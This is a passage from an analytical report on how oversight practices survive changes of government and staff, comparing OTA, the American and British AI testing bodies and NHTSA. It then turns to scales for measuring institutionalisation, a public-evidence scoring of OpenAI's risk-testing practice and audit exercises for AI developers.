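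That office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gradually made the work permanent and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The function had therefore returned after a seven-year gap, at a different agency. It is probably safer there. GAO has thousands of employees and many other duties, so a politician who cut its technology assessments could not claim to have abolished an agency.

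GAO's success also made it harder to bring OTA back. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) instead. The CRS report *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) says the academy did not evaluate reviving OTA because Congress had been building up GAO's capacity since 2002. According to the American Institute of Physics, another of the academy's reasons was that a revived office would remain open to the kind of political attack that ended the first one. Supporters have kept trying under new names, and *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) lists proposals for a Congressional Office of Technology and a Center for Scientific and Technical Assessment.

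### The American AI centre and its three names

President Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress had not passed a law establishing it. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a change in purpose as well as name. The old institute assessed AI risks and published safety benchmarks. The new centre was to promote American competitiveness, examine foreign models and focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

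The centre was renamed again in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an order that federal agencies stop saying "artificial intelligence", and by mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This time its duties stayed almost the same as those in Lutnick's announcement, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

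Much of the work continued under the new names.

| Activity | AI Safety Institute, to June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to autumn 2026 | Under its present name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both renegotiated; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added | Still voluntary |
| Published evaluations | One model each from Anthropic and OpenAI | Mainly Chinese models | None found by December 2026 |
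| Guidance on methods | Draft on preventing misuse | Review of how to monitor models after release | Draft on measuring uplift |
| International network of institutes | Hosted its first meeting | Hosted members again in December 2025 | Unclear |

The testing agreements are the best evidence of continuity. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the centre kept its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, after changing them to suit the new administration's priorities. It signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements provide for testing models before their release. The new administration had more of these agreements than Biden's did, even though it had revoked his order on AI.

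The centre's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick to ask for an explanation. Khanna (2026) says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that, according to press reports, the White House ousted him. The director of NIST has also run the centre since Fall left.

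The centre kept testing through all this, according to two people who knew its work and spoke to the newsletter Transformer in the summer of 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also notes that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was still the centre's head of AI safety. He had joined under Biden, so at least one senior person could tell newcomers how the early tests worked. Transformer's main funder is the AI safety donor Coefficient Giving, and the article argues for a stronger centre, but its account of the testing agrees with what the centre later published.

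### What the centre may publish

In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, describes this as a pause while officials carried out a new executive order. The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities.

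Some of the centre's work still came out during the pause. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models of its kind. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, appeared the same month. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* therefore overstated the case in November when it said that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two weeks later, the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it.

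The centre now rarely publishes findings that could embarrass the administration or an American company. Its first published evaluations, at the end of 2024, covered models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since the first renaming, its main evaluations have covered Chinese models, including DeepSeek in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking that November (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*) and later Kimi K3. Even these evaluations have narrowed in scope. Khanna complained that the centre no longer reported whether Chinese models spread propaganda or censored their answers.

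In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces his letter, which argues mainly that publishing tests helps American developers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. The two assessments released in July are the kind of work he wanted published, though there is no evidence that his letter influenced their release.

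Some of the testing may also have moved into the classified programme. That could be reasonable for a test that reveals how to attack a power grid. But successors at the centre and engineers at AI developers can't learn from classified tests unless they have clearance.

It is less clear whether the centre's results affect anything. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then came under pressure to restore access. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of the models days beforehand, but the decision came out of a struggle between the president's advisers, and the tests had little influence. Ines's test is in the same position once the people at the release meeting stop waiting for its score.

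The White House may now be bringing the centre closer to those decisions. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior officials would move to the White House. The Associated Press found that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It also found that some observers feared the centre's findings would be softened to please the industry, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money. Both could happen, because reporting to the White House could make it easier for the centre to get a hearing but harder for it to stay independent.

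### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a task force that it had given £100 million earlier that year. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias or free speech. The US government renamed its own institute four months later and narrowed its mandate in much the same way.

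The British institute has a much larger budget than the American centre. The institute has given its budget as £66 million a year. The Associated Press puts the centre's allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer counts $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year government loan, and says the institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also says the institute has more than three times as many staff.

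The British institute has also lost senior people. Its director, Oliver Ilott, moved to another government post in 2025, and an interim director took over that September. The interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Having an interim director is less of a problem because the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stayed. She has been at the institute for years and also advises the prime minister on AI.

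UK AISI also kept running its tests through the election and its renaming. These include short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. The institute reported in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, compared with around a tenth in early 2024, when Sunak was still prime minister. Staff could make that comparison only because they had kept the tasks and scoring similar enough. In the summer of 2026, the institute published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same kind of tasks, compared them with its 2025 results, and planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way.

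The institute keeps most of those tasks private. If a future government closed the institute, the tasks could be lost or sit unused in an archive. Inspect, the institute's software for running tests, is far better protected because the institute made it public in May 2024, two months before the election, under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. METR has moved its own tests onto Inspect, and developers outside the British government help to maintain it. A minister could stop paying for improvements but could not withdraw the copies already in use.

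Companies' cooperation is harder to preserve than software. Neither the British institute nor the American centre can require a developer to hand over a model. Developers keep giving the British institute access, perhaps because it finds weaknesses in their models. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The American centre may have found some that the companies did not publish. Even so, a developer's engineers are more likely to welcome testers back if the previous tests gave them faults to fix.

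### A regulator that can demand reports

Unlike either AI institute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require carmakers to hand over information, fine them if they don't, and make them recall dangerous vehicles, under laws that date from the 1960s. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes that happened while an automated driving system was in use, or within 30 seconds of its use. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's, that steer and brake while a person supervises. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for leaving important details out of its reports on a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

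In February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed recently hired staff across the government. NHTSA lost about 30 people, according to press reports, including several from its Office of Automation Safety, a small group it had set up in 2023. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, was leading the administration's cost-cutting at the time. Many more NHTSA staff accepted offers to resign that spring, and the agency expected to lose more than a quarter of its workforce.

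The crash-reporting order survived in a weaker form. From June 2025, companies had five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and they no longer had to report some less serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Some of this was sensible, since carmakers had complained about the paperwork and reports written in a day are often incomplete. But with fewer minor crashes on record, investigators are less likely to notice a fault before it kills someone.

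NHTSA also continued to investigate. In August 2025 it began to examine why Tesla had submitted many of its crash reports late. In October it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations such as running red lights, and another into Waymo's driverless cars after one passed a stopped school bus. Waymo recalled its software that December.

Losing specialists did not stop NHTSA from opening major cases within the year, probably in part because a separate, older office investigates defects. Its staff can open a case from complaints, crash reports and videos without waiting for the automation specialists. The specialists may matter more later, when somebody has to judge whether a company's new software fixes the fault. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot began in 2021 and took more than two years to produce a recall. If the cuts have made such work slower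 or worse, it could take just as long for that to become clear in the 2025 cases.

### Law, money, staff or demand?

The table sets the four bodies side by side.

| | OTA | American AI centre | British AI institute | NHTSA's work on automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Act of 1972, never repealed | None of its own | None of its own | Safety laws with powers of enforcement |
| Money | $22 million, then closing costs only | About $10 million a year plus a loan | £100 million for the first task force, later £66 million a year | Part of a large agency's budget |
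| Staff | All lost | Three directors gone since 2025; some senior experts stayed | Director replaced; chief technology officer stayed | Several specialists dismissed; agency lost over a quarter of its staff |
| Mandate | Unchanged on paper | Narrowed to national security and competitiveness | Narrowed to security | Unchanged, with lighter reporting |
| Output | Ended; GAO resumed similar work in 2002 | Testing continued; fewer kinds of public findings | Continued and grew | Major investigations continued |

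What a law does seems to matter more than whether there is one. OTA closed despite having a law, while the two AI institutes are still open without one. The 1972 Act allowed Congress to have an office, whereas NHTSA's laws also place duties on carmakers, who must report crashes even if half the people who read the reports have left. A bill now before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the American AI centre's role into law and let Congress give it up to $20 million a year. That would make the centre harder to abolish and easier to recruit for, but Congress could still withhold the money and companies could still refuse a test.

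Funding explains whether an office exists and largely explains how much it can do. The British institute could hardly have built its tests on the American centre's budget. But the American centre's funding did not fall in June 2026, when it was ordered to stop publishing. Staff losses explain even less, because NHTSA lost many people and kept opening cases, and the American centre signed three new agreements within weeks of losing a director.

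Demand from whoever controls the budget and the permission to publish probably explains the most. Ministers from both of Britain's main parties wanted to know what AI models could do. The Trump administration wanted assessments of Chinese models and got them. OTA had users in both parties, and committees were still asking it for studies when it closed, but the leaders who wrote the budget wanted a visible cut more than they wanted the studies. Budd's letter is similar because it asked for publication, which a senator can't order.

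The explanation that a body survives because someone important wanted it can fit any outcome, since demand can be inferred afterward from whether the body survived. To test it, a researcher would have to measure demand before the change of government, for example by recording who requested an office's work and whether they sat on the committee that funded it, and then check whether that demand predicted which offices survived.

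Four cases are too few to show how law, money, staff and demand each affect whether practices last. Even if each factor could only be strong or weak, there would be 16 combinations, and these bodies cover at most four. The cases are also not independent. One administration changed both NHTSA and the American AI centre, and the centre and the British institute copied each other's methods and tested models together. The British institute has also had an easier time than the American centre, because Labour had not campaigned against it and it has not yet faced a government that wants to close it.

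## How to tell whether a practice is institutionalised

To predict whether the British institute's tests would survive a hostile government, or whether Ines's test will survive her leaving, people have to rely on what they can observe beforehand. Researchers have been building measures of institutionalisation since the 1970s, mostly for public services and health programmes. There is little evidence that these measures predict survival, but they are still a good guide to what to look for.

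### Counting what a practice has survived

Robert Yin's RAND report *Changing Urban Bureaucracies* studies how six types of innovation, including police computer systems and computer-assisted teaching, became standard practice in American city governments. Yin classed ten kinds of event in the life of a practice as passages or cycles. A passage is a change in formal status, such as a move from a temporary grant to the city's own budget. A cycle is a recurring event that the practice has to survive, such as the yearly budget or the arrival of new staff. The more passages and cycles a practice had completed, the more routinised Yin considered it.

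Moving the two engineers' fees from a grant into the company's budget would be a passage for Ines's test, and surviving the next budget round would be a cycle. A five-year-old test that has always had the same owner and donor may have completed fewer passages and cycles than a two-year-old test that has changed owners twice.

Anyone with access to the records can count such events, but the meaning of the total is less clear. In *A Critique of Life Histories of Innovation*, a university course paper, Buckstead (1987) notes that Yin visited 19 cities and telephoned 90 other places but didn't report in his article how often each event occurred. Buckstead also asks whether the events cause a practice to become routine or merely reflect that it has. If a manager gave the test a permanent budget because she already valued it, giving another test the same budget may not make anyone value it.

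Yin also described three stages. Supporters first improvise to keep the practice going, then it spreads into the organisation's routines, and finally it "disappears", meaning that nobody thinks of it as new any more. *Integrating new practices*, a study of hospitals, found much the same stages. Some nurses, for example, had come to use teach-back, in which patients repeat instructions in their own words, as a normal part of their work. Outsiders may therefore not hear about a company's best-established safety test, because nobody there thinks it worth announcing.

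### What staff know, do and expect of each other

Goodman and Dean (1982), in *Creating Long-Term Organizational Change*, measured institutionalisation by interviewing people about the practice and looking for five "facets".

| Facet | In the case of the water-plant test |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Staff know how to run it and what should happen after a bad score |
| Performance | They run it when a new model arrives |
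| Preference | They privately think it is worth doing |
| Norms | They know that colleagues do it too, and agree that it is proper |
| Values | They share the wider belief behind it, for example that a developer should look for serious harm before a release |

Goodman and Dean expected the facets to develop in this order and called a practice institutionalised only if it had reached norms or values. So if the rest of the company regarded the test as Tomas's hobby, it would not be institutionalised, even if he understood it, ran it and enjoyed it.

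They tried this at nine organisations that were four or five years into a major change, with 25 to 30 hours of interviews at each. They estimated the share of interviewees who met each facet and scored the facet low (up to a third), medium (up to two-thirds) or high. The scores are rough because they relied on their own estimates and combined several behaviours into one score, and they presented the study as a way to generate ideas. The programmes had generally started well, but one programme of self-managing work groups showed no sign of institutionalisation after five years.

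How often people do something can be a misleading measure of whether a practice is institutionalised. Workers in new self-managing groups swapped jobs constantly while they were learning them, and less once everyone could do every job. At another workplace, every worker at first talked to their counterpart on the next shift, but later each crew sent one representative. Goodman and Dean did not count either change as a decline, because the workers could still do each other's jobs and the crews still communicated. Similarly, a company that hasn't delayed a release for two years may still be able to delay one, but someone would need to check whether it can.

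They considered the failure to train newcomers a major cause of decline. As untrained people join, a smaller share of the staff follows the practice. Ignoring it then has fewer consequences, so even fewer people follow it. Few of the organisations had any way to notice this.

### The Level of Institutionalization scale

The best-known questionnaire is the Level of Institutionalization scale, which Robert Goodman, Kenneth McLeroy, Allan Steckler and Rick Hoyle published in 1993 for health programmes. It has 15 three-part questions, or 45 items in all, answered on a four-point scale. They cover four sides of an organisation: delivering the programme, staffing it, supplying it with money and other resources, and managing it. Each side has two subscales, one for how routine the programme is and one for its "niche saturation", or how close it has come to its greatest useful extent.

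Moullin, Sklar and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing the pragmatic measurement of sustainment*, reviewed it alongside ten other measures. They report values of Cronbach's alpha between 0.44 and 0.86. Alpha shows how far the answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, and in its simplest form the formula is:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. In a subscale of four questions, an alpha of 0.86 requires an average correlation of about 0.61, while 0.44 requires only about 0.16. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7, so the answers added up in the weakest subscale may have little to do with each other. Another review, *Outcomes for implementation science*, nevertheless rated the scale "excellent" for reliability. Both reviews can be right if one rated the whole questionnaire and the other listed its weakest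 subscale, but anyone using a single subscale should go by the lower figure.

The four subscales for routines also correlate with each other at 0.85 on average. A company that scores well on staffing will nearly always score well on money too, so the questionnaire will rarely show which of the two is about to fail. According to Moullin and colleagues, only senior administrators can complete the questionnaire. Those administrators may not know that the second reader has stopped reading.

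In *Assessing the level of institutionalization of donor-funded anti-retroviral therapy (ART) programs*, Zakumumpa, Kwiringira and colleagues (2018) used an adapted scale to score how institutionalised HIV treatment was at 195 health facilities in Uganda, where donors paid for an estimated 85 percent of the national HIV response. The highest score was 26.8 out of a possible 32, and the lowest was 2.7. The researchers then spent two or three weeks at each of the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring facilities, checking for such things as treatment procedures pinned to noticeboards and manuals that staff had written themselves. The high-scoring facilities credited continued training and keeping their trained staff, while the low-scoring facilities had lost theirs.

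The top scorer was a regional hospital with 24,407 HIV patients, and the lowest was a small clinic with 19. A clinic that small has little use for a steering committee or its own manual, so the scale may partly measure size. A large AI developer would probably also score high, regardless of what its managers did with bad results. The researchers did not wait to see whether the high scorers kept treating people after donors withdrew, which would be the most useful thing to know.

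The scores are also hard to compare between studies. Eight subscales worth one to four points each should give a total of at least 8, so the Ugandan team presumably gave zero for some answers. *Sustainability of the whole-community project '10,000 Steps'*, which used the same scale for an exercise campaign, counted a routines score as high only if it was above 5, so that team must have used different point values.

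Newer questionnaires have stronger statistical support. Moullin and colleagues report an average internal consistency (alpha) of 0.88 for the subscales of the Program Sustainability Assessment Tool, which its developers tested on 592 people in 252 public health programmes. But consistent answers can still be wrong. *The Avahan Transition*, on a large HIV programme in India that passed from a private donor to the government, compared scores on a 12-item scale with whether sites said their programme had changed a lot after the handover. The correlation was in the expected direction, but it was weak (−0.17) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

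### Memory, adaptation, values and rules

In *La pérennisation organisationnelle des projets pilotes en promotion de la santé*, Pluye, Potvin and Denis (2000) proposed that researchers studying whether pilot projects last should look at routines rather than the more popular idea of institutionalisation. In later work, Pluye and colleagues identified routines by four characteristics: memory, adaptation, values and rules. In Ines's company, memory would include the marked answers and the reasons for rejecting forty requests. Adaptation would mean that staff rewrite the requests as models change. Values would show in what people say about the test when nobody is auditing them. Rules would set who must run the test and when.

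Adaptation is the most useful addition for AI. With a yearly budget and a page in the handbook, Ines's outdated test, which always returns a score of zero, would meet many of Yin's passages and cycles. It would do badly on adaptation, because nobody had changed its requests in five years.

### Ten indicators for an AI developer

The following indicators combine these measures with what earlier cases suggest about AI developers. Nobody has tested them as a scale, and they work better as a list of documents to ask for than as a way to rank companies.

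| Indicator | Evidence that counts | Who can see it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring budget | Staff hours and computing time in at least two yearly budgets | Finance staff, auditors | The money may stay while testers make fewer attempts |
| Named post filled after a departure | Dates when one holder left and the next began; powers in the job description | Often outsiders | The successor may have the title but no power to delay a launch |
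| Current written procedure | A version that matches what staff did for the latest model | Staff; outsiders see only published frameworks | Someone may keep the document up to date while nobody uses it |
| Training for newcomers | Recent joiners have scored old answers and compared their marks with the originals | Staff, auditors | A record of attendance is weak evidence of skill |
| Test run on each main model | Dated results for the version that customers got | Readers of system cards, in part | The results may come from an earlier version |
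| Release gate | A launch record that nobody can close without a score or a signed waiver | Staff, auditors | A gate that has never stopped anything may not work |
| Recorded adverse decision | A delay, restriction or cancelled launch that an auditor can trace to a result | Outsiders, if the company announces it | The company may have had another reason, such as bad publicity |
| Log of waivers and amendments | Every exception and rule change, with a name and a reason | Mostly staff and auditors | Waivers may become rare because someone loosened the threshold |
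| Repair and deliberate retirement | Notes on faults, and on what replaced each old test | Readers of system cards, in part | The replacement may be easier to pass |
| First release after the founder left | The same quality of work without the founder's help | Staff; outsiders in part | The founder may have prepared it all before leaving |

Some signs that a practice is institutionalised can appear very early. *An organizational perspective on the long-term sustainability of a nursing best practice* describes a health centre where the signs of an established programme included a section in the orientation for new nurses, a yearly survey of bedsores and pain, and entries in the electronic patient record. Managers had set up most of these in the programme's first few years. An auditor should therefore ask whether training for newcomers exists and how many times newcomers have taken it.

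An indicator is also of little use if everybody meets it. The Avahan researchers dropped four of their 16 original questions, some because nearly every site scored high on them. A published safety framework would now be a poor indicator for the same reason, since laws in California and Europe require large developers to publish one. An adverse decision is much more informative, because a company has to give something up to make one.

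An auditor with only a day could use a shorter World Bank test, described in *Evaluating the Process and Extent of Institutionalization*. It checks for a formal mandate, consistent production of relevant reports, and adequate resources. Researchers applied it to a unit in Burkina Faso that answered urgent questions about health policy, after the unit's European Union funding ended. The test's main weakness for assessing AI safety practices is that a safety team could meet all three criteria and still never influence a release.

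### Scoring OpenAI from public evidence

OpenAI's assessment of catastrophic risks is a good case for testing the indicators because its leadership has changed so often. In the following table, an indicator gets 1 if public evidence supports it, 0 if public evidence contradicts it, and 0.5 if the evidence is mixed. In May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left, the separate Preparedness team still had its first head, Aleksander Mądry.

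| Indicator | May 2024 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring budget | Unknown | Unknown |
| Post filled after a departure | Unknown; the first head was still there | 0.5; filled in February, but no head named since July |
| Written procedure | 1; framework of December 2023 | 1; framework of April 2025 |
| Training for newcomers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Test run on latest main model | 1; GPT-4o | 1; GPT-6 Astra |
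| Release gate | Unknown; a rule existed on paper | Unknown; a rule existed on paper |
| Adverse decision | Unknown; no public rating required one | 1; Astra rated Critical and restricted |
| Log of waivers and amendments | Unknown | Unknown |
| Repair and retirement | Unknown; too early to compare | 0.5; reasons given for some tests but not for Cyber Range |
| First release after the founder left | Unknown; he had not left | 1; tests continued with o1 |
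| **Points from known indicators** | **2 out of 2** | **5 out of 6** |

The release gate indicator remains "unknown" for 2026 because the Astra decisions already count under another indicator, and outsiders have not seen whether staff could have released the model without a rating.

Whether OpenAI has improved depends entirely on what one does with the unknowns.

| Treatment of unknowns | May 2024 | Autumn 2026 |
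|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Leave out | 100% | 83% |
| Count as 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| Count as 1 | 100% | 90% |

Because of the unknowns, the honest way to report OpenAI's score is as a range, from 20 to 100 percent in May 2024 and from 50 to 90 percent in autumn 2026. A critic could count the unknowns as failures and report that the score had more than doubled from a very low start, while a company could leave them out and report two excellent scores. The second range lies inside the first, so the public evidence does not show whether the practice became more or less firmly established, though it does show that outsiders know much more than they did.

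Counting unknowns as half assumes that good and bad facts are equally likely to stay hidden. But a company is more likely to publish facts that reflect well on it, so the hidden ones are probably somewhat worse than average. Some facts, though, stay private simply because no company publishes its staff training records.

The scores also depend on small judgements. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it said it had assessed the model under its framework, and it published the details three months later. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests into about a week, though OpenAI said it had not cut corners. Scoring this case 0.5 would lower the May 2024 score, excluding unknowns, from 100 to 75 percent, and autumn 2026 would then look better than May 2024 instead of worse. The last indicator depends on which departure and which release one chooses. In April 2025, around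 the time Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up the post, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. Counting that as the next release would lower the score.

Two of the indicators could not have been met in May 2024, because nobody had left yet. Some of the apparent progress comes from the practice being older, as with Yin's cycles. OpenAI could settle most of the other indicators by showing an auditor two years of budgets, the training records, a launch record and the log of waivers.

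### What surviving four departures proves

Testing for catastrophic risks at OpenAI has arguably continued through four changes of leadership. Mądry, Candela and Dylan Scandinaro each stopped leading Preparedness, and Johannes Heidecke left as head of safety systems. Even a quite fragile practice could have survived all four changes, so this record is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Suppose the practice has the same probability p of surviving each departure, and that the departures are independent. The chance of surviving all four is then p⁴. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of p at which such a good record would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

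p⁴ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

The record therefore rules out, at the usual standard, survival rates below about 47 percent, but the practice could still have only a slightly better than even chance of surviving the next departure. If it had lapsed after one of the four departures, the bound would be about 25 percent. Showing by this method that the rate is at least 90 percent would require 29 departures without a lapse.

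Even 47 percent is probably too high, because neither assumption fits the case well. The departures were not independent. The reported end of Scandinaro's role and Heidecke's exit came in the same month, and observers judge both by the tests on the same model, Astra. Counting those two as one event leaves three events and lowers the bound to 37 percent. The practice may also have survived every time for a single reason, such as one experienced engineer who stayed throughout. In that case, the four departures amount to about one trial, the bound is 5 percent, and the first real test would come when she left.

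The departures were not comparable, because Mądry moved to another job at OpenAI, whereas Heidecke left the company. Early departures may also make later ones easier, because staff learn to hand work over, or harder, because each handover loses some of the original reasoning.

Choosing cases because they survived can also mislead researchers. If 30 safety tests at various companies each had a 60 percent chance of surviving any departure, about four would still be running after each had been through four departures (30 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 3.9). Those four would have survived by chance, so a researcher who asked what made them so durable would be looking for a difference that didn't exist.

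### Tests for insiders and auditors

Somebody with access to the company does not have to wait for departures. The most useful exercise is to have a newcomer repeat an evaluation from the documents alone. For the water-plant test, it could work like this:

1. The auditor picks a competent engineer who has never worked on the test, and a model that the company tested some time ago and still has in storage.
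2. The newcomer gets the code, the requests, the scoring guide and the usual computing time, but may not speak to Ines, Tomas or the two original readers. If the guide calls for plant specialists, she has to find two new ones.
3. She writes down every question she would have asked, and what she assumed when she found no answer.
4. Her readers score the stored answers from the original run. This shows whether the scoring has changed, without any variation in what the model wrote.
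5. She then runs the whole test again and compares the new result with the old one.
6. Tomas goes through her questions and adds the missing answers to the guide.

The comparison should go answer by answer. Suppose the original pair of readers marked 9 of the 300 answers as usable, and the new pair also marks 9, but only 4 answers are on both lists. Both scores are 3 percent, so anyone comparing only the totals would think the handover was perfect. The two pairs also agree on 290 of the 300 answers, or 97 percent, but almost entirely because most answers are obviously harmless. Of the 14 answers that either pair marked as usable, they agree on only 4. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, is about 0.43, which most researchers would call moderate at best.

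Having a newcomer reproduce a test score from the documentation is a small effort compared with the harm of losing the test, though each newcomer can do it only once, because afterwards they know too much. The exercise does not show whether the test is still useful or whether the company acts on its scores, since a well-documented test would pass easily even if it were obsolete or everyone ignored the results.

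An auditor can check whether a test affects decisions by tracing how the company used past results. For each of three recent models, she would find out when the score arrived, who read it before the launch decision, and what they changed in response. If a score arrived two days after the decision, the test did not influence that release. She should choose the models herself, since the company is likely to suggest the ones where the process worked.

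She can also use Goodman and Dean's method and ask 20 people separately, including product managers and recent hires, what would happen if the next model scored 5 percent. If 15 of them say the release would wait for a fix or a signed waiver, the rule is well known. If the safety staff all say so but the product managers say someone would "look into it", the rule is a norm only within a team that does not control the launch.

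A planned absence is a milder version of a departure. American bank regulators recommend that employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off each year, mainly because fraud often surfaces when someone else does their work. Tomas could take his two weeks during a release, with his phone off. If his colleagues run the test late, skip the second reading or find that only he has the password, they can fix the problem when he returns.

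A company can rehearse a launch to test whether a bad score would still stop it, which is the hardest thing to observe. With the agreement of the chief executive or the board, an auditor could put a false failing score into the file for a practice release and see who notices, who has the authority to act, and how long it takes. The auditor would have to keep the exercise away from real launches and tell everyone afterwards, or staff might start to suspect that genuine warnings were drills. A product manager who finds a reason to go ahead in a rehearsal, with no customers waiting and no money at stake, would be even more likely to find one in a real launch.
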